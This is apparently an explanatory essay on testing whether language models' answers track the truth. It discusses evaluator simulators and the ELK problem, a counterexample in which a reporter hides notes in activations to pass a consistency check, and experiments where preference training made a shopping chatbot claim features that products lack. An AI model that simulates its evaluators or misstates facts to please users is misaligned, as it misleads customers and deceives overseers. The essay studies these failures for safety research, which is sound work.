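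Experiments with people face a further obstacle. Pearl explains that to measure a natural direct effect, researchers would have to observe the same patient with and without the drug, because they can't otherwise know how much aspirin he would have taken in each case. Developers are better placed because they can train several copies of a model from the same starting point. They could give some copies text in which the museum is shut and others text in which it is open, and pair each kind of text with ratings for "shut" in some copies and ratings for "open" in others. That would fill in all four rows of the table, provided the altered text resembled what people would have written if the museum had been open.

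## Which change counts: the training history, the prompt or the internal state

Retrained copies show what a model would have answered if the museum had been open on Mondays while people were writing the training text. A tourist may instead want to know whether the model's answer would change if the museum started opening on Mondays today. A model without a search tool would keep answering "shut", because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training ends. So "if the museum were open on Mondays, the model would say so" may be true if we imagine that the museum started opening on Mondays years ago, but false if it started this morning.

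### Three places to make the change

A model computes its answer from its weights, w, and its input, x, which includes the user's question and anything a search tool has added. On the way it computes its activations, h. In outline:

h = g(w, x)

answer = k(w, x, h)

A tester can change any of the three.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a different answer shows |
|---|---|---|
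| The training text, and so the weights | The question | What the model learns depends on what people wrote |
| The evidence in the prompt or from a search tool | The weights | The finished model responds to new evidence |
| The activations | The weights and the question | The internal state affects the answer |

Retraining comes closest to Nozick's condition, because a change in the museum's hours can spread through visitors' posts and raters' opinions before it reaches the model. But the tester changes the text rather than the museum, so she has to assume that her text matches what people would have written if the hours had changed. She is also comparing two models that can differ by chance, for example because they read their training text in different orders. Suppose nine in ten copies answer "shut" after training on one text, and eight in ten answer "open" after training on the other.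 The text clearly affects the answer, but a tester who trained only one copy on each text would miss this pattern 28% of the time. She could instead train a finished model further on invented documents about the new hours, which takes less computing, but this shows only how text added late in training can affect a model that has already learned the old hours.

Changing the prompt is much easier. The tester pastes in a notice that the museum now opens on Mondays and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model can use evidence, but the test doesn't show why the model answered "shut" without the notice. A forged notice would probably have changed the answer too.

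To find out whether a chatbot's answer depends on the museum, someone needs a notice that changes when the museum's hours do. Reynolds proposes a similar experiment, comparing a frozen copy of a record with a live connection to the same source, both when the source changes and when it doesn't. A chatbot with a saved copy of the museum's website would keep answering "shut" after the museum updated the site, while one with a live connection could answer "open".

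Even then, the chatbot may not get the new hours. Reynolds points out that a search index may be out of date, that software which splits documents into chunks may deliver only half a record, and that a passage may match a question's wording but not its content. The chatbot might find "open on Mondays" without the next line, "in August only", or the hours of the other museum across the square. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when it looks like consulting a source but doesn't really constrain the answer.

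Editing a model's activations can test whether its internal state affects its output, but not whether facts affect that state. The edits to the Othello model, for example, showed that its representation of the board affected its moves. But suppose a tester finds a pattern of activations that goes with "open", strengthens it, and gets the answer "open". The pattern might encode the museum's hours or what raters believe about them, and strengthening it could change the answer in either case. Similarly, the operators in Nozick's tank story can't learn from their control over the man's beliefs whether those beliefs normally depend on where he is.

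In the Othello case, the other link was easy to supply because the moves in the input determine the board position. In the museum case, the tester would have to combine an edit with one of the other changes. She could show the model the new notice, record how the activations differ, and add that difference to a run without the notice. If the model then answers "open", the result shows that the notice affects the activations and that those same activations affect the answer. She still wouldn't know how the model came to answer "shut" from memory.

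### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to its target if a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces or accepts. Answerability is derivative if the system inherits it from people's past corrections, and live if a mismatch that arises now can still change the output. He assesses the "arrangement", which is the model together with the prompts, records, tools and reviewers used for the task. A model that works alone with fixed weights can have only derivative answerability. If a newspaper corrected its listing of a museum's hours and the model learned from the corrected version, the model still benefits from that correction, but it will not benefit from one the newspaper prints today.

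Reynolds calls an arrangement's ability to detect and repair new mistakes "corrective control", which requires five features. Suppose the museum started opening on Mondays this week, but a chatbot with a search tool has drafted the answer "shut".

1. Target access: the new hours reach the chatbot, for example through the museum's website.
2. Detectability: the chatbot can register that its draft conflicts with the website.
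3. Checking-route independence: the website doesn't just repeat the chatbot's error, as it would if its editor had copied the hours from the old guidebook.
4. Attribution: the conflict is specific enough to act on. "Monday hours have changed" is specific enough, but "some visitor information is out of date" isn't.
5. Effective uptake: the chatbot can change its answer to "open" before the tourist relies on it.

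All five must lie on one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that checks it against a separate standard and raises correct alerts, which everybody ignores. This arrangement lacks only effective uptake. Because the people who ignore the alerts are part of the arrangement, Reynolds counts this as a lack of capacity, not just a poor record of using it.

Independence is harder to establish, since a separate checker may still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Reynolds discusses a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that sends each proposed action to a second program, which can block destructive actions. Anthropic gave this program more information about the agent's working environment, but Reynolds knows of no one who has measured whether its errors then overlapped less with the agent's.

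A correction may also be short-lived. If a tourist describes the museum's new sign, the chatbot may change its answer for him but tell the next tourist that the museum is shut, because the first conversation didn't change the model's weights. Some products save notes and load them in later sessions, which makes the correction last longer.

Reynolds applies the same distinction to training against verifiable rewards, where a program such as a proof checker or unit tests scores the answers. All five features can be present while that program runs, because it detects errors by a standard other than approval and training changes the model in response. This control ends when training stops. The model keeps a stronger derivative answerability than approval alone would have given it, but a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still has no way to check whether a new figure is right.

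How much this matters depends on the fact. Since 12 × 13 will still be 156 next year, a model that has learned to multiply properly needs no updates about it. By contrast, a program that checked answers against the museum's booking system would have rewarded opening hours that may since have changed. A checker can also test too few cases. For example, one that tested only 12 × 13 and 12 × 14 would have rewarded the raters' faulty shortcut.

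A model that learned the museum's hours from excellent sources may therefore pass the retraining test, yet have no way to detect a change in the hours. Another that learned only rumours may still give the right hours because it checks the website. The second model would do worse than the first on the retraining test but better on a test with a live notice.

### Which method to hold constant

Both sensitivity and safety consider only cases where the model forms its state by the same method, so we have to decide whether a retrained copy uses the same method as the original. If the method is "learning from what people write", the copy uses it too, and the model's answer may well be sensitive. If the method is "computing an answer with these weights", the retrained copy is irrelevant because its weights are different.

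Under the narrower description, the weights and prompt are fixed, so the model gives the same answer whatever the museum does, leaving aside any random choice of words. None of its answers about facts that could have been otherwise would be sensitive, and whether an answer was safe would depend only on how easily the fact could have changed. The answer "shut" would be safe because museums seldom change their hours, even if the model had learned it from raters who guessed.

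This is the generality problem that Williamson accepts for safety. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raised it against the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and this process belongs to endless types. It is an instance of seeing, and of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. Because the window glass is solid, it is also an instance of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly.

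In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch (2018) shows how the generality problem affects sensitivity and safety. Lizzie believes that it is raining because her trustworthy roommate Laura has just come in from the rain and told her so. If it had been dry, Laura would have stayed out longer, and Lizzie would still have believed it was raining because she would have checked a faulty weather app that was showing last week's rain. Lizzie seems to know that it is raining, so we have to exclude the app by holding her method constant. But her method could be "trusting testimony", which includes testimony from unreliable people, or "trusting Laura about weather she has just seen", which doesn't.

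We can build a similar case for the museum. Suppose a chatbot searches a museum's website only when the museum has posted a change of hours, as museums always do. Otherwise it answers from memory, which is good on museums and poor on medieval tax law. The user is a tax historian on holiday, who could easily have asked about his work. He asks about Monday, the museum has posted no change, and the chatbot correctly answers "shut" from memory. On the wider version of safety, which also counts errors about other claims, the results are:

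| Description of the method | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | No | No |
| Answering from memory about this museum | No | Yes |
| Answering questions about museums | Yes | Yes |
| Answering this user | Yes | No |

If the museum had started opening on Mondays, it would have posted the change, and the chatbot would have searched and answered "open". Descriptions that mention memory exclude this case because they require the chatbot to answer without searching. The answer is unsafe under any description broad enough to include tax law. All four descriptions are true of what the chatbot did.

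Baker-Hytch thinks that for some beliefs no description of the method works. A historian, Richard, concludes that King Alberich freed a people from slavery. He has excellent evidence, including a careful chronicle and coins reading "We thank Alberich", and he is right. But an assassin's bolt once missed the king by millimetres. If it had hit him, the slaves would have revolted and escaped, leaving monuments and records that would have led Richard to the same conclusion, which would then have been false. If his method is "inferring from archaeological finds and manuscripts of the period", his belief is neither sensitive nor safe, though he seems to know it. If his method is "inferring from these particular finds and manuscripts", the belief is still insensitive, since the same evidence would lead him to the same conclusion. It is now safe, but only because the description excludes almost every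 case where he might have gone wrong. A model's answer about a famous museum may rest on thousands of pages, so it resembles Richard's belief more than Lizzie's.

How we describe the method also affects a common argument for preferring safety to sensitivity, which is that only safety preserves closure. Zhao, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure*, considers someone who sees a dachshund, knows that it is a dog and infers that it isn't a wolf. If the dachshund hadn't been there, a wolf would have been, and she would have taken it for a dog. If her method is "inferring from the belief that it is a dog", her conclusion is insensitive and unsafe. If it is "inferring from the knowledge that it is a dog", the method can't lead to a false conclusion, so her conclusion passes both tests. Zhao concludes that closure holds for both conditions or for neither.

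A tester could do the same thing by accident. If she described the model's method as "copying raters who are right", every answer the model copied would pass.

### Ways to choose a description

Conee and Feldman say that a solution must follow a general rule, give plausible results and avoid descriptions that already contain the verdict, such as "belief based on adequate evidence". They compare choosing a description case by case to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then calling each winner suitable.

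One proposal is to use people's ordinary descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Erik Olsson bases this on psychological research from the 1970s, in which people overwhelmingly named objects at a middle level of generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found similar agreement about how the characters had formed their beliefs. People would probably agree that the chatbot "remembered" the museum's hours. But Conee and Feldman object that everyday types mix good beliefs with bad ones. With a quick glance, you can see that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has. "Remembering" likewise covers both the chatbot's good answers on museums and its bad ones on tax law.

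Kelly Becker's rule, as Baker-Hytch reports it, is to choose the narrowest description of how a belief was formed that mentions only what helped to cause the belief and leaves out what the belief is about. This excludes "answering this user" if the user's identity made no difference, and it excludes "answering from memory about this museum" because it names the subject. The rule allows "answering from memory on a subject that the training text covered heavily". Under that description, the answer is safe if the chatbot's memory is good on such subjects.

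Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, classifies mental processes by the steps they follow. Looking up a product in a table, adding repeatedly and multiplying digit by digit are different algorithms for the same task. He then adds parameters, general variables such as attention that affect how the algorithm runs. His scheme would separate the raters' shortcut from proper multiplication even where both give 156. For a model, the amount of training text on a subject might count as a parameter. But Lyons designed the scheme for reliabilism and doesn't argue that it suits Nozick's methods. He also sets aside how far back in time a process goes and whether someone must have acquired it reliably. For a trained model, that is the question of whether training is part of the method, so his scheme doesn't determine whether the retrained copies count.

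Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, suggests assessing each part of a belief separately. Suppose you see £200 on the table and hear that Tina is buying something from a friend. Later her friend Sam arrives with an oddly shaped box, and you hear an electric guitar from her room. You conclude that Tina has bought an electric guitar from Sam for £200. The money is your reason for believing the price, and if you had seen £400 you would have believed a different one. Wallbridge requires your way of responding to each kind of reason to be reliable. This gives the right result for the museum that is shut by order of the city. The model gets "by order of the city" from a reliable list, but its method for judging whether museums are shut relies on a guidebook that is often wrong, so the whole answer fails.

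Alvin Goldman doubts that we need a precise description. In his example (also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia), Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and concludes that her technique is reliable, although he can't say exactly what it is. His conclusion is reasonable as long as she keeps playing in similar conditions, but to predict how she would do outdoors in a strong wind, he would need to know more about her technique. Similarly, a tester who has seen a model answer only questions that its raters got right would need to know more about how the model works to predict how it would do on questions they got wrong.

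Success rates also change over time. The philosopher Matthew Frise asks when we should measure the reliability of believing a weather forecast, since forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago. A model with fixed weights becomes less reliable as the facts change, even though it computes its answers in the same way. If 3% of museums change their hours each year and none change them back, a model that was right about every museum when its developers collected the text will be right about only 91% of them three years later.

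Other philosophers, including John Greco and Mark Heller, hold that the right description depends on the context of the conversation. A tourist and a developer could then judge the same answer differently without either being wrong. That is reasonable for everyday talk about knowledge, but it lets a tester choose whichever description produces the result she hoped for.

Reynolds's answer is more useful to her. He would describe the process by the routes through which facts reach the chatbot's answer and the history of those routes, and he would settle this description before seeing any results. The description must then predict new cases. "Answers museum questions reliably" and "answers from memory unless the museum posts a change" both fit everything the chatbot has done so far, but only the second predicts that it will answer "shut" when a museum starts opening on Mondays without posting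 a notice.

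## Whether behaviour can separate a truthful model from an evaluator simulator

An evaluator simulator is a model that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge true. If the evaluator is a person, it is also called a human simulator. Its answers differ from a truthful model's only where the evaluator is wrong. Developers would like a training method that is certain to produce a truthful model or, failing that, a way to tell from a trained model's answers which kind they have.

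### The diamond in the vault

The ELK problem, which prompted Demski's domino example, comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper poses the problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for people to follow, so people watch the diamond through a camera. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

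Some actions would produce good footage but a bad outcome. For example, a thief might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after such a trick, the predictor has to take the trick into account, so its activations presumably encode the trick. The problem is getting the system to report it.

The reporter answers questions using the predictor's activations. The obvious approach is to train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and anyone watching can tell what happened. Developers would hope that it still answers correctly in cases too hard for people to judge.

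Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's account of the scene into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

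| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief swaps it for a fake | A diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The training cases all resemble the top two rows, where both reporters score perfectly. Comparing the top row with the bottom one is a fixed-opinion test, because the diamond's fate changes while a viewer's opinion stays the same.

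### Better evaluators and better simulators

A natural response is to train on harder cases. Christiano and colleagues examined this idea through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any situation, however unlikely, where the method would produce the wrong reporter. They focused on the worst case because they feared a method that works on today's systems might suddenly fail on more capable ones.

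In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person watching, and then labels the case correctly. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. The watcher checks flaws 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this watcher is penalised, while the direct translator isn't.

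The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough watcher, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would label all the training cases correctly and fail only when the system exploited a physical effect that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people about such effects, but the reporter could then simulate people with assistants. Christiano and colleagues suspect the predictor might still encode facts that these people miss, because training a network to predict something may take less computing than explaining it to anyone.

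Similarly, if the museum raters swap their guidebook for weekly phone calls, the model may simply become a simulator of people who phone museums.

### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show what affects what, as in the earlier diagram of the museum. The variables are facts about the environment, an agent's decisions, and the score the agent is trained to maximise. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides.

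In their main example, an agent answers questions about the weather after reading a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed:

```
sunshine  →  measurements  →  answer
                    ↘          ↙
                       score
```

Somebody asks whether the sun was shining. The weather report doesn't include sunshine, so sunshine is a latent variable, meaning a variable that a given party doesn't observe. The agent can still make an informed guess because sunshine affects the temperature. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the weather report, but they have nothing to check an answer about sunshine against, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

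Whether something is latent depends on the observer and can change. Neptune was latent for astronomers while they could only infer its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. ELK is concerned with variables that are latent for the people asking the questions.

Friedl and colleagues then separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the fact, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and they mislead him, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee, whose linesmen are perfect, overrules them because he wrongly thinks they took bribes. His call is also honest, but it is wrong through his own fault.

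Developers usually can't see what the agent believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. They might instead reward true answers and hope that this produces honest ones. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide in a wide class of environments if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. An accurate world model then assigns the true answer a probability of 1. A very capable agent's model is close to the accurate one, and the agent's best guess is correct once its model assigns the true answer a probability above 50%.

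The requirement that observations settle the question is hard to meet. A chatbot without a search tool has no information that settles whether a museum changed its hours last week, so its honest answer may be false. Rewarding true answers still encourages it to give its best guess.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

The next step is to add an evaluator that gives the agent a point whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. The outcome depends on whether the evaluator makes mistakes in training and, if so, what kind.

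Suppose raters score a model's answers about the opening hours of 1,000 museums and are wrong about 50 of them, always because their guidebook gives a village museum the hours of the nearest town's. An evaluator simulator can learn this pattern and score 1,000, while a truthful model scores 950. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable in this way, every agent that maximises its score is an evaluator simulator. If the 50 mistakes are random slips instead, nobody can predict which museums the raters will get wrong. The true hours are then also the best guess at what the raters will say, so both models score 950.

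The more surprising theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two possible goals, giving the answer that the evidence best supports and giving the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers achieve both goals there.
3. An agent that always pursues agreement with the evaluator therefore gets the best possible training score.
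4. By assumption, the evaluator is wrong in some circumstances outside training. There, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though its own model of the world favours the right one.
5. If the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce this agent.

Such a method therefore can't guarantee an honest agent. The abstract claims more broadly that no training method based on feedback about behaviour can guarantee one, but the formal theorem covers only "indifferent" methods, those that, for all the developers know, could produce either agent.

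Once we grant the premise that training might produce any top-scoring agent, we only have to show that a simulator is among them. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator, so a method that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would still fall short of the guarantee. It also doesn't give the evaluator's error rate outside training, which may be low if the raters are careful.

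Some of the other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers are assumed to describe the world with the same variables, and every question is assumed to refer unambiguously to one of them. A real predictor might have no variable for "diamond", which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

### Ways to break the tie

Training methods favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, so a developer could hope that they favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that representation. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from us, the translation may be long and complicated, and simulating a person may be simpler.

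The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later held a competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers would then make the predictor more complex in small steps, in the hope that updating an honest reporter would always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. The organisers' counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a new way of predicting alongside the old one. The reporter then needs a new translation for the new part, and simulating a person for that part may be easier than learning the translation.

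Experiments give little reason to expect that training will favour truth by default. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting true answers from models without labels for the difficult questions. Some methods used correct labels for much easier questions, and others used no labels. In one experiment, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt described a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The methods became less accurate, even though the character's agreement carried no information about which solution was right. On other data, most methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent to the model, such as a statement's political leaning, even when the prompt asked about its truth. None of the methods was reliable across the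 paper's tests. These results show that a method given a few correct labels for easy questions can still follow something other than truth, but they don't show that training produces evaluator simulators, because the character was not a rater.

Another option is to stop training on approval. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns from statements labelled by their source. The training data would record the guidebook's entry as "the guidebook lists the museum as shut on Mondays". The system would treat "the museum is shut on Mondays" as a separate, latent statement and assign it a probability according to how well it explains the evidence. If visitors' photographs and ticket records both point to Monday opening, the museum being open on Mondays would explain both, and the guidebook's entry could be explained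 as a misprint.

Bengio and colleagues' approach removes the reward for pleasing an evaluator, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will interpret "the museum is shut" as a claim about the museum. The system might interpret it as a claim about what well-informed people would say. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will settle on the factual interpretation because facts explain many sources at once, and they call this a premise that needs testing. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), since the network could encode beliefs that it can't express as statements.

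Friedl and colleagues also mention using a model's internals to provide the feedback. If developers could read the model's beliefs reliably, they could reward it for reporting them. But a probe might be right throughout training and wrong elsewhere. Reporting the belief and reporting whatever the probe detects would then earn the same reward in training, which is much the same problem as with the raters. Work in this direction continues at the Alignment Research Center, whose executive director describes its agenda in the 2026 post *returning to arc* as finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect misalignment.

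### Editing the predictor

The fixed-opinion test suggests a more direct way to use internals. The prize results describe two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. A direct translator gives different answers in the two worlds, while a human simulator gives the same answer in both. Developers might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's activations.

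A reporter could earn this reward without tracking the diamond. Suppose a person who saw the footage would put the chance of theft at one in ten. The reporter could use the predictor's activations as a source of randomness and answer "stolen" in one case out of ten. Its answers would vary with the activations but would be unrelated to whether the diamond had been stolen.

Abram Demski's proposal in *ELK Thought Dump* asks for the right changes, not just for variety. (It is separate from his suggestion to define knowledge by conditional probability.) Under this proposal, the reporter has to answer questions and also show how to edit the predictor so that a different answer would be correct. In the version that the Alignment Research Center describes, training would work like this:

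1. People take a case and ask what would follow if one answer had been different, for example if a thief had taken the diamond.
2. The procedure looks for the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter answer "stolen".
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed activations.
4. The reporter answers other questions from the new activations, without any record of the request.
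5. People judge whether its answers fit together.

People could use this procedure to run the fixed-opinion test by asking for a theft that leaves the footage unchanged. A direct translator can meet the request, because the predictor encodes the diamond's position separately from the picture of it. A simple human simulator can't, because it bases its answer on the footage, so the answer won't change from "safe" to "stolen" unless the footage changes.

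As with other tests that edit activations, passing this one would not show that the activations depend on the diamond. That dependence has to come from the predictor's training, which favours encoding a theft if the theft will at some point affect what the camera shows.

Demski himself found a counterexample. A bad reporter could write a note, such as "pretend that the diamond is gone", into part of the predictor's activations and check for it when answering later questions. If it found a note, it would simulate a person who believes what the note says. Otherwise, it would simulate a person as usual. Its answers would then be consistent with each other. The Alignment Research Center adds that a note is probably a smaller change than a realistic theft, so a search for the smallest change would favour the bad reporter.

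Demski points out that such a reporter would look suspicious because it would read the same place for every question, and he asks whether this could be used to repair the proposal. The organisers' other counterexample makes a repair harder, because an honest reporter may also have to gather its answers from all over the predictor, and from different places in different cases. For example, if the predictor lists facts in the order it detected them, nobody can decide in advance which activations an honest edit should change.

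The Alignment Research Center still gave the proposal a prize, one of 32 awarded for 197 entries, because it overcame the counterexamples the organisers had already published. Their new counterexamples describe what a reporter could do in the worst case, and are not evidence that a real reporter would leave itself notes.

### What answers can rule out

The theorem is about what a training method can guarantee. A tester can still learn a lot from a finished model's answers if she knows something its evaluator doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer, let only non-experts or deliberately handicapped annotators supervise the model, then check the result against the experts' answers.

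Suppose a tester phones museums until she finds 100 whose hours the raters have wrong, including some open on Mondays and some closed. The model gives the right hours for all 100. A simulator of those raters would have been wrong every time, so she can conclude that the model isn't simply copying them on museums like these. If the 100 are a random sample, she can be 95% confident that the model is wrong about fewer than roughly 3% of such museums. If the model had repeated the raters' mistakes, she would have found a fault, but she would still have to check whether the model learned them from the raters or from pretraining text that contained the same mistakes.

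Her result doesn't automatically extend to medieval tax law. Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the general point in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests can find failures and set limits on them within the range tested, but can't distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour there.

Behaviour in one setting sometimes restricts what a system will do in another, but not always enough to predict its choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts their effects on its usual patients. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level, which only two in five of the usual patients have naturally. Two models of how the disease works fit all the results so far but favour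 different treatments for the new patients, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one choice an AI might make in new circumstances. The condition is generally easier to meet if those circumstances were already common in the old setting. The result assumes that the AI always chooses the best option according to its model of the world, and that observers know what it is trying to maximise. Our tester doesn't know whether the model is trying to maximise truth or approval, so she can't rely on the condition to predict how it will behave when its raters are wrong, and she has to include such cases in her test.

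Even a model that answers all of those cases correctly might be simulating someone as well informed as the tester, who knew the right hours. The Alignment Research Center raises this problem for proposals to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators. The model may learn to simulate an evaluator more careful than any in the series, and it would then fail only where that evaluator would be fooled. A tester could rule this out only with questions that every available evaluator gets wrong, and nobody would know the correct answers to those questions.

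Testers can record a model's answer to any question whose correct answer will eventually come to light, then check it later. Before September 1846, for example, an astronomer could have written down a model's answer about where Neptune was and waited for Galle to observe the planet. A correct answer that contradicted every astronomer of the day could not have come from simulating any of them. Testers cannot use this method if the answer never comes to light, as with a fake diamond that nobody ever examines.

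## What experiments on model answers show

A tester who invents the facts knows the right answer. She can make up a product, tell a chatbot its features, then change one feature and see whether the chatbot's description changes too. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping assistant before and after preference training.

In each of the 1,200 scenarios, a customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and wants a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The customer can see only the prices, while the chatbot also has a table of features. The researchers wrote three versions of the cheapest product's entry for the wanted feature: present, absent or not specified. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. A second model read each reply and recorded what the chatbot had claimed.

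These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, before and after preference training:

| Feature in the chatbot's table | Claimed it was present | Was uncertain | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

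Training improved adherence but made sensitivity much worse. The trained model almost always said that the feature was present when it was. When the feature was absent, the model did not claim that it was present 88.2% of the time before training, but only 32.1% afterwards. Roush's thresholds are always above one half, so the trained model fails her sensitivity condition. Training moved Llama-3-8b a long way towards saying that every product has every feature, which would give it perfect adherence and no sensitivity.

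These rates cover many scenarios, whereas sensitivity concerns a single state. But each scenario appeared in all three versions, so the rates set bounds on how often the claim can have depended on the feature. If the model answers each version once, then in 76% to 88% of scenarios before training, it claims the feature is present when it is and stops claiming this when the feature is removed. After training, this happens in only 30% to 32%.

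If half the products have the feature, the untrained model is right about 88% of the time when it says a product has it, and the trained model is right 59% of the time.

Liang and colleagues summarise the whole table with Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. An older model, Llama-2-7b, showed the same pattern. Its rate of claiming that an absent feature was present rose from 18.8% to 70.9%, and its percentages imply that Cramér's V fell from about 0.43 to 0.21.

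The researchers call this a loss of "adherence" to the truth, meaning that the model's claims follow the truth less closely. In Nozick's terms, however, adherence rose and sensitivity fell.

The odds that the model would claim the feature was present changed most when the table didn't specify it, rising about 21-fold, compared with 16-fold when the table listed it as absent. Some claims about unspecified features might be true of a real product, but only by luck, because the model had no information about those features.

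### What the feedback rewarded

To train these models, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, if anything, and chose which of two conversations it preferred. It made this choice before finding out whether the product had the feature.

The researchers also scored each decision by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the wanted feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price at which the feature was available, divided by the price the customer paid. During training, the customer's satisfaction rose while this score fell. For Llama-2-7b, the average score ended up below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing.

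The simulated customer stands in for human raters, so its opinion counts as rater opinion. The museum raters had a guidebook, but the customer learned about the product only from the chatbot. The chatbot could therefore earn a higher reward by changing the customer's opinion, whereas a model that copies the museum raters earns its reward by matching an opinion they already hold.

This is one reason the shopping experiment only approximates the fixed-opinion test. The customer's wish for the feature stays the same across the three versions, and so does the answer that would please the customer most, but nobody has a fixed belief about whether the product has the feature. The researchers also changed the prompt, not the training, so the results show only how the finished model responds to new evidence.

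Comparing the model before and after training is still useful. Before training, the model could usually read the table and report it correctly, so its false claims afterwards can't just be due to the table being too hard to read.

In other training runs, Liang and colleagues let the simulated customer see the outcome of the purchase before giving feedback. Satisfaction and the value of the purchase then rose together. In one test, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. The model trained on immediate feedback gave the wrong answer that two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight gave the correct answer that none did. This fits Reynolds's argument that raters need evidence that changes with the facts.

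### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to say the opposite. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a measure that compares a model's statements to a customer with its apparent beliefs.

To estimate the belief, they ask the model directly whether the product has the feature and record the probability, p, that it gives to "yes". The claim, y, is 1 if the model told the customer that the feature was present and 0 otherwise. The Bullshit Index is then

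BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y across many products.

Suppose p is 90% for two televisions and 10% for two others. If the model tells customers that only the first two have the feature, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for one of the others, r falls to about 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an r of −1, so its index would also be 0. This fits Frankfurt's account, since a consistent liar isn't indifferent to the truth.

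After preference training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it believed, rather than much more confused about the products.

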